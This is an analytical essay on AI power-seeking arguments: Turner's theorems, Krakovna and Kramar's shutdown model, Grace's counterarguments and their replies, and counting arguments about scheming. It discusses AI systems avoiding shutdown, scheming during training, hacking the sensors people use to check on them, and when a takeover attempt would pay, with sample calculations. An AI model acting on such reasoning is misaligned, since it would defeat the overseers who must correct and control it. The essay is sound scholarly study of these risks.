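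Turner accepted that convergence disappears for "most" goals about such states, but replied that the goals we might want to give an AI are much more structured than a random assignment of rewards to complete histories. This seems right, but it means we have to judge which goals are realistic before we count them.

Ofer concluded that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. Ofer wrote that the paper dealt with avoiding shutdown and did not show that agents converge on several means. An earlier version had presented resource acquisition by far-sighted agents as a theorem, but the final version presented it only as a conjecture. Turner agreed that the paper was not such a proof but thought its caveats already made this clear.

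### Reward and what a network learns

The objections about loops and slippery floors assume that optimal policies are worth studying. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told Turner in an early forum discussion that thinking about them was misguided. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would resemble a cheat sheet more than skill at a task. He could say almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world. He added that a network might learn goals very different from the reward functions that researchers can write down.

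Turner answered that one should understand the simple case first and then ask what changes for less capable agents. He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring Ngo had made his own work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about an agent that plans using its own internal utility function.

In September 2021, Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that building AI to maximise an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a transformative AI. He based this partly on the theorems, so at that stage he was using them to criticise a way of designing AI and was not questioning their relevance.

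Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in June 2022. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenged the connection between reward and goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded action. The network doesn't have to have the number as a goal, or even represent it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argued that we should not expect training to produce such agents by default.

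This creates two gaps between the original theorems and a trained system. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching dock A. It may never find the best route, in which case its policy isn't optimal. It may also have learned to head for the lamp above the dock, or to turn left at the door. If so, the optimal policy for the engineers' reward function is a poor guide to what the robot will do in another building. Turner came to think that the first power-seeking paper mistakenly treated reward as the agent's target, and that the second did so to a lesser degree. He added disclaimers to the first.

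His essay also has limits. The LessWrong forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly, without building a model of the world to plan with. Even for those methods, the essay doesn't rule out power-seeking. For example, a robot that has learned to care about lamps might still avoid being switched off. To find out whether it would, we need a theory of the goals that training leaves possible.

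### Krakovna and Kramar's trained agents

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of the AI company DeepMind tried to supply one. They assume that a network learns a goal in training, and that we can write this goal as a reward function, though not necessarily the one used to train it. They then collect every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call this the training-compatible goal set.

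They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always have a coin at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did in training, so both goals are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar next imagine the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. It has never visited the shutdown state or any of the other states it can now reach. Rewards for unvisited states made no difference to what was optimal in training, so we can swap them and still have a training-compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar can therefore apply Turner and Tadepalli's swapping argument within the smaller set of training-compatible goals.

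The shutdown reward counts only once in their model, but the agent can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. To compare shutdown with one of these states, they add up the agent's visits to that state, weighting a visit at step *t* by γ to the power *t* − 1. If the total is greater than 1, and the shutdown state has a high enough reward to make shutdown optimal, swapping the two states' rewards makes shutdown no longer optimal. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the non-indifferent goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

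Suppose our robot learned its job in another building and now enters the corridor with three docks for the first time. It can reach dock A in one step and stay there, which gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). It reaches B or C one step later, for a total of γ/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.9, the totals are 10, 9 and 9, so all three docks count and at least three quarters of the goals lead the robot away from the switch. If γ = 0.4, only dock A counts because only its total is above 1, and the guaranteed share falls to one half.

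This brings the theorems closer to trained agents, because goals that conflict with the agent's behaviour in training no longer count. It also makes a prediction about a new situation, which Turner and colleagues had not tried to do for trained networks. But the authors list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
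- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate γ is high.
- The agent can't reach any state it visited in training from the new one.

Krakovna and Kramar's model gives survival an advantage before we count any goals. Suppose that being off has a reward of 1, each dock has a reward of only 0.2, and γ = 0.9. Staying at dock A then yields 0.2 × 10 = 2 in total, while the robot collects the reward for being off only once. It therefore avoids the switch, even though being off has five times the reward of any dock. In Turner and colleagues' model, a robot that is off keeps collecting the reward, so it would press the switch. The advantage in Krakovna and Kramar's model depends on the assumption about negative rewards, because if every state had the same negative reward, their robot would also press the switch to stop the losses.

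The last assumption does not allow for an obvious precaution, which is to practise shutdown in training so that the robot already knows the off state. Swapping the off state's reward with that of an unvisited dock might then conflict with what the robot did in training, in which case the proof would no longer hold. The result also depends on training picking a goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar have narrowed the set of goals, but they still infer a probability from a count of the goals within it. They asked for future work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

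### Turner's regret

A year later, Turner (2024) was much harsher about the theorems than most outside critics have been. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a LessWrong post from March 2024, he wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the widespread idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named his two papers as examples.

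Turner had not found a mistake in the proofs. The post is mainly about the fear that a language model will secretly pursue its own goals after pretraining and light training on human feedback. It explicitly excludes systems that people purposely train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about training an AI on outcomes for so long that it learns to pursue goals in many situations. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea and that someone who trains for agency might well get it, though he did not think disaster would follow by default. His regret is therefore weaker evidence about such agents than about the language models he had in mind.

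Turner has also revised the argument that led him to this view. Writing about the language models of 2025, he kept his claim that a reward function does not by definition become the trained system's goal, but withdrew one of his reasons for doubting that systems would learn to seek reward. In 2022 he had assumed that a network would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen a tendency to seek it. Language models already have that concept before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it on its own.

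## What did Katja Grace object to in 2022, and how was she answered?

Turner's doubts were about how training shapes an agent. Katja Grace asked whether an agent that did come out of training with a definite goal would find it worthwhile to take over the world. Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers and collects data on how fast the technology advances. In August 2022, she listed the gaps she saw in the usual argument for existential risk, or "x-risk", in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She had long been looking for weak points in it. Filan (2021) had interviewed her about them the year before, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, named her and Robin Hanson as having written good critiques "more than a decade ago".

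Grace first reconstructs the argument in three steps.

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goals may make itself more consistent in pursuing them.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control from humans, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

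Instrumental convergence supports the second step. Suppose one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other. If most goals give an agent this kind of reason to take resources, even harmless-sounding goals put an AI in conflict with people.

Grace allowed that some of the gaps she had identified might be filled. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that most of the gaps either had been dealt with in other work or disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument. Nate Soares of MIRI answered on Twitter in about forty words. Another reply, on the LessWrong forum,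 was an attempt to find the points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

Grace thinks the argument uses "goal-directed" in several senses. It can describe a utility maximiser, which judges everything by one standard and takes any opportunity that scores well on it, and so has a reason to control whatever affects the result. It can also describe a system that tends to bring about an outcome in many circumstances but doesn't take every opportunity to do so.

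Her example is a thermostat. A slightly better one adjusts the heating more cleverly, and a better one still also opens and closes the windows. A far better one keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research and "building a vast mining empire". No physical system maximises perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they reliably promote an outcome but resemble maximisers even less than humans do.

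One such system might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Grace expects it could tidy a house reliably. But it would not search for strange new ways to do so, and it would disable its off switch only if one of its reflexes happened to have that effect.

Grace sees incentives both for and against choosing such a machine over a maximiser. A maximiser leaves its user less planning to do. But if maximisers tend to do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, users have a reason to avoid them, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She pictured an economy in which most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to change the world. She wrote this before companies began to sell AI agents widely.

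Soares replied that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". Jenner and Treutlein gave a reason to think so. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, however it works internally. For an easy objective, such as driving a car from one place to another, they agree with Grace that the system need not be dangerous. But if humanity as a whole can't yet achieve the objective, a system that achieves it must have found a route that people haven't. Jenner and Treutlein expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

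They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. Some, such as preventing all diseases, are hard from the start, and others become hard through competition. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election for one party without being dangerous, but once the other party has one too, each needs a system that can beat the other's.

This reply works against the reflex machine, which can't find new routes to anything, but it does not establish that new routes will be dangerous. A system might find a cure nobody else could find by a new route that consists entirely of chemistry. Jenner and Treutlein can't assume that most successful plans for hard objectives involve gaining power over people, because that is what the convergence thesis was supposed to show.

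A LessWrong commenter made a better objection to Grace's point about incentives, arguing that users will avoid maximisers only if maximisers cause noticeable trouble. A maximiser that understood its situation would work out what its users expected and satisfy them until it was ready to act, so there might be no moderate damage beforehand to put users off.

The LessWrong reply about cruxes concedes that people may build pseudo-agents first, but predicts that superintelligent systems will come from AIs that rewrite themselves and will end up as maximisers. If an economy of pseudo-agents instead develops its successors slowly, the need for trust and reliability might favour less ambitious designs. On this view, the danger depends on how the systems are developed, which Grace had also treated as an open question.

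### Values that are nearly right

The second step also requires the AI's goals to be disastrously different from ours. Grace points out that people's values differ, so "human values" covers a region of possible values. She would expect a future shaped by an AI with values in that region to be about as good as one shaped by other people. A larger region around it contains agents with worse values whom we can keep in line with incentives. For example, particularly evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable because it would not be in their interests. Grace suspects that this larger region shrinks as agents become more capable, but does not disappear.

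She also doubts that training will leave an AI's values far from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, had argued that human value is fragile. For example, if we left boredom out of an AI's values, it might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also stops looking human, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone writing a list from memory might omit a whole component, but systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors.

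Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the AI's utility for every possible outcome is within ε of ours. The AI can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so we lose at most 2ε by letting it choose. On a scale from 0 to 1, if every error is at most 0.01, we lose at most 0.02.

But the error might be small almost everywhere and enormous in a few places. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 plans. It gives 999 of them scores of 0.95 or less, each within 0.01 of the plan's true value. It gives the last plan a score of 1, although its true value is 0. The average error is only about 0.011, but an agent that looks for the highest score will choose the worthless plan. Jenner and Treutlein's example is an AI that hacks all the sensors people use to check on it. If the AI has learned to value what looks good to people, it will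 score this plan highly and so have a reason to gain control of the sensors.

Soares made a similar objection in his short answer, writing "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI can learn what a face is, but if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, the result won't look much like a human face. Some commenters thought he had misunderstood the technology, because image generators draw typical faces and do not search for the most face-like image. One reported that the most probable setting of such a generator gives a normal face. Others replied that an agent choosing plans does search for the best one, so the relevant comparison is a search for the most face-like image.

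Another critic pointed out that, however image generators work, people are much better at recognising faces than good futures or good plans. They recognise faces almost perfectly, so they notice when a generator gets one wrong, but they may approve of futures or plans that are terrible. An AI trained on their judgements could learn these mistakes along with their values.

This difference answers the analogy with faces, but it does not show that trained systems will contain dangerous errors or search hard enough to exploit them. Grace's main claim in this part of her essay therefore still holds. We have to ask how close is close enough, but we need to measure closeness by the worst plans the AI might choose rather than by the average error.

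### Goals that end soon

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it would then miss future games. Grace replies that a player who cares most about winning the current timed game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. She argues that even a utility maximiser has a reason to alter the universe drastically only if it gives enough weight to the distant future. In a footnote she makes a further exception for agents whose goals are easy to satisfy completely.

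How far ahead a robot looks can determine whether it gathers resources first. A robot can deliver one parcel a day for ever, or it can spend 100 days collecting vehicles and then deliver ten a day. With a discount factor of γ per day, the first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second is worth 10 × γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). The second is better only if 10 × γ¹⁰⁰ is more than 1, so γ must be above about 0.977. A robot that discounts the future by 3 percent a day will therefore keep delivering one parcel a day instead of collecting vehicles.

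Grace noted that humans often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals. She was unsure whether training for short-term goals would produce long-term ones anyway.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that people do have goals that stretch over a century. More importantly, they think an AI could take over the world in less than a year. If so, taking over could easily be the natural way to achieve a goal only a few years off. In the parcel example, a robot that needs only 10 days to collect its vehicles will do so as long as γ is above 0.794. Even fairly impatient agents can therefore have reason to gather resources if they can do it quickly. This is the right kind of reply, but it depends on a bold estimate of how quickly an AI could take over, and it does not apply to goals that end within hours.

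According to the LessWrong reply about cruxes, short-term goals would probably be unstable when an AI modifies itself, because any long-term component would tend to grow. This assumes the goals have a long-term component to begin with. But even an agent that cares only about today has no reason to protect its short-term outlook from changes that take effect tomorrow, so Bostrom's argument for goal preservation doesn't show that it would stay short-sighted.

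Richard Ngo, another insider, had already restricted the thesis in this way in 2020. He wrote that the link between convergent goals and dangerous power-seeking applies only to agents whose final goals are "large-scale enough to benefit" from the convergent ones. The agent must also identify those convergent goals and pursue them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An agent's goals are large-scale, in his sense, when its choices respond to effects over large distances and long periods. He thought superintelligent systems might be even less focused on large-scale goals than humans are.

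Under Ngo's essay, a reader asked about Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Ngo replied that the example skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. A system rewarded for solving maths problems in a setting where it can only think may learn the goal of solving them by thinking, rather than by any means possible.

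Ngo compared this to wanting to put a cup on a table. If it turned out that he first had to bring about world peace, he would say "never mind then" rather than adopt world peace as an instrumental goal. His wish depends on a lot of unspoken context about which cup, which table and what kinds of action he has in mind. On this view, a goal is large-scale only if the agent pursues it outside its usual context. Another reader objected that this was a difference in how much of an agent the system is, not in its goal. Described that way, Ngo's example closely resembles Grace's pseudo-agents.

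Ngo also gave a reason to expect large-scale goals, which Grace does not answer in her essay. Humans evolved in small groups, with little selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some people want to influence the whole world for centuries. Goals learned in a small setting can therefore grow in a larger one. He added that developers will probably aim for AI that can weigh worldwide effects over years or decades, because some jobs, such as running a company, require it.

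### When a takeover attempt pays

Even if an AI maximises and cares about the future, Grace doubts that many realistic goals would lead it to take over the universe. One of her own goals is to find "some good romance". She accepts that ruling the universe would help with this if it were free, but it is "super duper duper expensive and hard", so she finds the idea laughable for almost any human goal. In Thorstad's later terms, she accepts Goal Realization and denies Goal Pursuit. Gallow later used decision theory to examine the gap between the two.

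Her argument has roughly these premises:

1. A rational agent will try to take over only if it expects this to serve its goals better than anything else it could do.
2. A takeover attempt is costly and can fail, and a failed attempt would leave most agents worse off than if they had not tried.
3. For most realistic goals, ordinary means work reasonably well, and control of the world would add little.
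4. So for most realistic goals, an attempt is worthwhile only if it is cheap and very likely to succeed.
5. Nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will usually be in that position.

So we do not yet have a good reason to expect most realistic goals to lead an AI to attempt a takeover.

Suppose an AI has a modest goal that it can achieve with a probability of 90 percent by ordinary means. If it takes over the world, the probability rises to 99 percent. If it tries and fails, people shut it down, and the probability is practically zero. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds. The attempt is better only if

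*p* × 0.99 > 0.90, that is, *p* > 0.909.

An AI with an 80 percent chance of taking over the world should therefore not try, because trying would reduce its chance of achieving its goal from 90 to about 79 percent. This result depends mostly on how likely the AI is to achieve its goal without a takeover.

| Chance of achieving the goal by ordinary means | Chance of success needed to make a takeover attempt worthwhile |
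|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 90.9% |
| 98% | 99.0% |

If ordinary means already give the AI more than a 99 percent chance, no attempt is worthwhile, even one certain to succeed. The table also leaves out the time and effort an attempt would take, which would raise the required chances further.

The threshold is very different for some goals that an AI can always advance further with more resources. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make a million by ordinary means or a billion by taking over the world, but a failed takeover leaves it with none. If it values every paperclip equally, attempting a takeover has the higher expected value whenever *p*, the chance of success, is above 1 in 1,000.

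But an agent can always prefer more and still have little to gain. Suppose its utility for *n* paperclips is *n*/(*n* + 100,000), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. A million paperclips then give it a utility of 0.909, and a billion give it 0.9999, so it again needs about a 91 percent chance of success to risk the million for the billion. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much a thousand times the resources would advance the agent's goal, not just on whether more is better.

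Grace's example of a harmless future suits her argument suspiciously well. In it, AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality", and people buy enormous amounts from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy. Market share can't go above 100 percent, and the limit to legal methods rules out most takeovers before the AI weighs their pros and cons. If the goal were to sell as many parcels as possible by any means, ruling the world might help much more. One commenter made the same point in Grace's defence, arguing that people often assume without much reason that an AI will want to fill the universe with whatever it values. An AI that likes to gather diamonds around itself may not care about diamonds in other galaxies.

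Bostrom had already allowed for the comparison in 2012, when he wrote that a machine calculating the decimals of pi might cooperate with people until it expected to get more decimals by destroying them. Carlsmith, with his billion-dollar cheque, had also pointed out the downsides before Grace did. Grace added a direct challenge to show that the downsides would be small enough. Popular statements of the thesis still tend to leave them out. On the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Instrumental Convergence* compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers need to do wherever they are going. But refuelling takes only five minutes, and hardly any driver would try to get fuel by seizing the refinery.

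### Would greater ability make it pay?

Grace anticipated the obvious answer, that a takeover would be far easier for an AI than for her. She agreed that it would probably be easier, but asked whether the difference would be large enough to turn a takeover from "laughably unhelpful" into "obviously always the best move".

Soares answered this part of her essay by saying that ribosomes, the tiny machines in living cells that build proteins, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He seems to mean that physics permits extraordinarily powerful technology and that a sufficiently intelligent agent could invent it. Such technology could raise *p* and lower the costs, but his answer leaves open how soon an AI would have it and how much a takeover would advance its goals.

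Jenner and Treutlein argued that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity. They did not answer the objection about costs separately. Grace had also offered corporations as a counterexample to the whole argument. Jenner and Treutlein replied that corporations have not taken over because they have no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. This explanation is the kind Grace's argument would lead us to expect, since it appeals to what corporations could achieve by trying to take over, not to what they want.

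Greater ability raises *p*, but it also makes ordinary means work better. Suppose a new version of the modest AI has a 95 percent chance of a successful takeover, up from 50 percent. If ordinary means still achieve its goal only 90 percent of the time, the attempt is now worth making. If its new skills also raise that figure to 98 percent, it would need a 99 percent chance of a successful takeover, so it should still not try. The old version of the AI that values every paperclip equally already had more than enough reason to try. Jenner and Treutlein's reply is therefore convincing for goals that gain a great deal from extra resources, but not for goals that ordinary means serve nearly as well as a takeover would.

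A commenter under their reply argued that *p* might not rise steadily either, because people will get better at controlling AI systems and may use some of them to monitor others. A modern soldier is far more powerful than one with a sword and shield, but still can't take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. An AI might do best by working for people in an economy where people own most of the property. The commenter thought the answer depended on whether AI systems would secretly cooperate with one another.

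One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this point well, and offered two other arguments. If AI improves very quickly, it might outgrow human institutions before they can adapt, which would again make *p* high. Or AI systems might never attempt a takeover. They would work within the system and break no laws that anyone noticed, while people who owned the economy on paper found it harder and harder to get what they wanted. Grace's calculation does not rule out this second possibility, because it is about whether an attempt is worthwhile. But this is a different argument for risk, and it does not need the claim that most goals make a takeover worth attempting.

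The LessWrong reply about cruxes concedes more. It argues that even if most AI systems would not find a takeover worthwhile, those that want to influence the universe over the long term would still seek power, so Grace would need to show that no superintelligent system has such a goal. This is a serious point about risk, because if each of 100 systems independently had a 2 percent chance of having such a goal, the chance that at least one had it would be about 87 percent.

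But this reply would depend little on the thesis that many different goals lead to power-seeking, because a single unusual goal would be enough. It also needs a reason to think the one system that tried to take over would succeed, since the other 99 systems and their owners would have strong reasons to stop it.

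## Do "most possible goals" tell us which goals AI systems will have?

The share of AI systems that would want to shape the far future depends on how AI systems get their goals. A counting argument is an inference from "most possible goals have property X" to "the goals of a real AI system will probably have property X", which bypasses the question of how the system gets its goals. The insiders' strongest objection is that an AI's goals come from its training, which is nothing like a random draw from all possible goals.

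People use claims about most possible goals to support two different conclusions: that an AI will probably not want what we want, and that it will probably want power. A robot that has learned to head for the lamp above its dock has a goal nobody intended, but power may be of little use to it.

### A count needs a measure

As with the reward placements in the power-seeking theorems, the share of possible goals with property X equals the probability of X only if every goal is equally likely. Every counting argument relies, explicitly or not, on what mathematicians call a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to sets of possibilities.

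If we treat all goals as equally likely because we know nothing about them, the result depends on how we list them. For example, the probability that an office assistant program turns out to be obedient would depend on what share of the listed goals involve obedience.

| List of possible goals | Number of goals | Share that are obedient |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the staff; do something else | 2 | 1/2 |
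| Obey the staff; collect stamps; collect coins; collect shells | 4 | 1/4 |
| Obey one particular member of a staff of 12; collect stamps; collect coins; collect shells | 15 | 4/5 |

The program is the same in every row. We only split "something else" into three goals, and then split "obey the staff" into twelve.

Relabelling has the same effect when the possibilities form a continuous range. Suppose a number *w* between 0 and 1 measures how much an assistant cares about staying switched on, and the assistant resists shutdown if *w* is above 1/2. If all values of *w* are equally likely, it resists with probability 1/2. We could just as well describe the same assistant by *v* = *w*². It resists if *v* is above 1/4, so if all values of *v* are equally likely, it resists with probability 3/4.

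*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about probability, to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. If you draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) "at random", how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The other end must then fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
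- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point must be in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint must lie within a smaller circle that has half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

The question has no answer until we specify how the chord is drawn. For AI, we would have to specify how training produces a goal. The post compares a list of goals to a map. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and some ways of describing AI minds can similarly make a group of goals look misleadingly large.

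### Garfinkel on the goal slot

Garfinkel raised doubts about the picture behind the counting argument several years before the philosophers did. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), a talk given in London, retold the standard story of an AI disaster. The owner of a paperclip factory receives a superintelligent machine with a slot for a goal. He writes "maximize paperclip production" on a note and puts the note in the slot, and the machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

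In this story the machine becomes capable first and gets its goal afterwards. Garfinkel called that "the reverse of the way machine learning research tends to look today". Researchers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback at the start, and the feedback directs the system's behaviour as it becomes more capable. It seems natural to ask what would happen with any goal we might put in if the machine is finished before it gets one, but when the goal develops along with the abilities, we should ask which goals the feedback is likely to produce.

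Garfinkel also pointed out that machines learn nuanced behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter, so he was unsure why human preferences should be so much harder to learn. He warned that he was not a technical researcher and that none of his concerns was decisive.

Garfinkel returned to the subject in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), where he used an analogy with aeroplanes. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and all but one leave at least one window open. Passengers still expect every window to be shut, because engineers don't choose a combination at random.

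The analogy is a reason not to treat an AI system's goal as a random draw, but it doesn't show that engineers will get the goal they want. Engineers can see whether a window is open, but they can't reliably read a network's goal from its millions or billions of numerical settings. The CoinRun player, for example, seemed to have the right goal until researchers moved the coin. Feedback rules out many goals, and the dispute is about which ones remain.

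### A parody about arithmetic

The best-known attack on counting came from two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were answering Carlsmith's report on scheming, which is when an AI plans to gain power while making people think that it shares their aims. The argument they attacked is roughly this:

1. To get high reward in training, an AI that does not schem​e needs fairly specific goals.
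2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because it behaves well in training in order to pursue its goal later.
3. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that get high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise includes a version of Goal Pursuit, the assumption that for most long-term goals, the best plan is to play along now and gain power later. Grace's point about the drawbacks of seeking power applies here too, because a system with a modest goal might gain nothing from such a plan.

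Belrose and Pope used a parody to attack the inference from that premise, without disputing the premise itself. A network that generalises, meaning that it correctly answers problems it has not seen, must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that only memorises its training problems can give any answers to the rest. So there are "more" networks that memorise, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one of those.

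They worked this out for an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. A function that gets all of these right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so there are 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 such functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. Real networks learn to add, but a function picked at random from this set would get only about one in 20,000 of the unseen problems right.

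Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, and ordinary training avoids them even when they are close to good ones. Belrose and Pope reported that Tom Goldstein and colleagues had produced such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on problems held back from training. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training ended at a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, although there were networks nearby with less than 53 percent, where guessing would give 50.

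The parody shows that a count of functions can be a very poor guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. If we applied it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect many dice to stand on a corner.

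The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most basic in the explanation of an event. Someone might then argue that we should count goals rather than functions, because an AI's goal explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope answered that an AI has no separate goal underneath its behaviour, only habits that different situations trigger, which people may find convenient to describe as a goal. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument, which people who reject the principle altogether do not need.

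Their example is a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans and picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. We might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But a very long search would probably turn up an absurd plan that happened to get a good rating, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, and not a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example is a good warning against assuming that a score inside a system works like a human desire. It is less convincing as a claim about all AI, since people book flights because they want to be in New York, and an AI could plan in a similar way.

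Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody does not support a figure that low, because schemers are not shown to be unlikely just because counting them fails to show that they are likely. The low figure depends on positive evidence, which the essay covers in only a few sentences. For instance, Belrose and Pope argued that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply once it sees a chance to escape.

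A draft of the essay also inspired the post in which Turner expressed regret about his theorems.

### Counting with weights

Carlsmith replied that he put more weight on a looser, "hazy" version of the argument. He reasoned that a wide variety of goals could lead to scheming, and we don't know which goals training favours, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He compared this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be strange to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food.

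If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability of a Chinese meal is 1,000/1,101, or about 91 percent. Suppose we then learn that Bob is 20 times as likely to pick any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one. The Mexican restaurants then have a total weight of 2,000 against 1,000 for the Chinese ones, and the probability of a Mexican meal is about 67 percent. The best guess changes from Chinese to Mexican because it depends on Bob's taste as well as the number of restaurants.

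Networks do not simply memorise, so training evidently favours some kinds of network. Carlsmith also argued that to conclude that training disfavours schemers, we would have to know which property it favours and whether schemers lack it. If training favours simple networks, for example, a schemer with a very simple goal might do well. He granted that scheming takes extra thinking, which could count against schemers.

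Another reply to Belrose and Pope's parody came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, in the discussion of their essay. He argued that we should count the ways of writing a program or setting up a network, not the functions it computes. Suppose all programs are 10 bits long. The correct rule is a function that takes 3 bits to specify, which leaves 7 bits free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs compute it. Twenty other functions memorise the data. Each takes 9 bits and leaves 1 free, so 2 programs compute each of them. Although 20 of the 21 functions memorise the data, 128 of the 168 programs, or 76 percent, follow the rule.

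This way of counting favours networks that generalise, which is what we observe. Hubinger's correction therefore shows that the parody does not refute *all* counting. But it helps the argument for scheming only if a similar count favours schemers, and nobody has done that count for a real network.

A commenter on the essay tried to explain why facts about most possible goals would tell us which goals AI systems will have. If an AI is already a capable strategist, almost any goal is compatible with its training, because the best way to serve the goal is to give the right answers until training is over. Training then doesn't favour one of these goals over another, and helpfulness is only one of many the AI could have. The commenter accepted that the argument doesn't apply where such strategic behaviour is not a realistic possibility, as with the CoinRun player. So it applies only to an AI that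 became a strategist before its goal had settled. If feedback shapes the goal earlier, as Garfinkel described, far fewer goals may remain possible by the time the AI can plan in this way.

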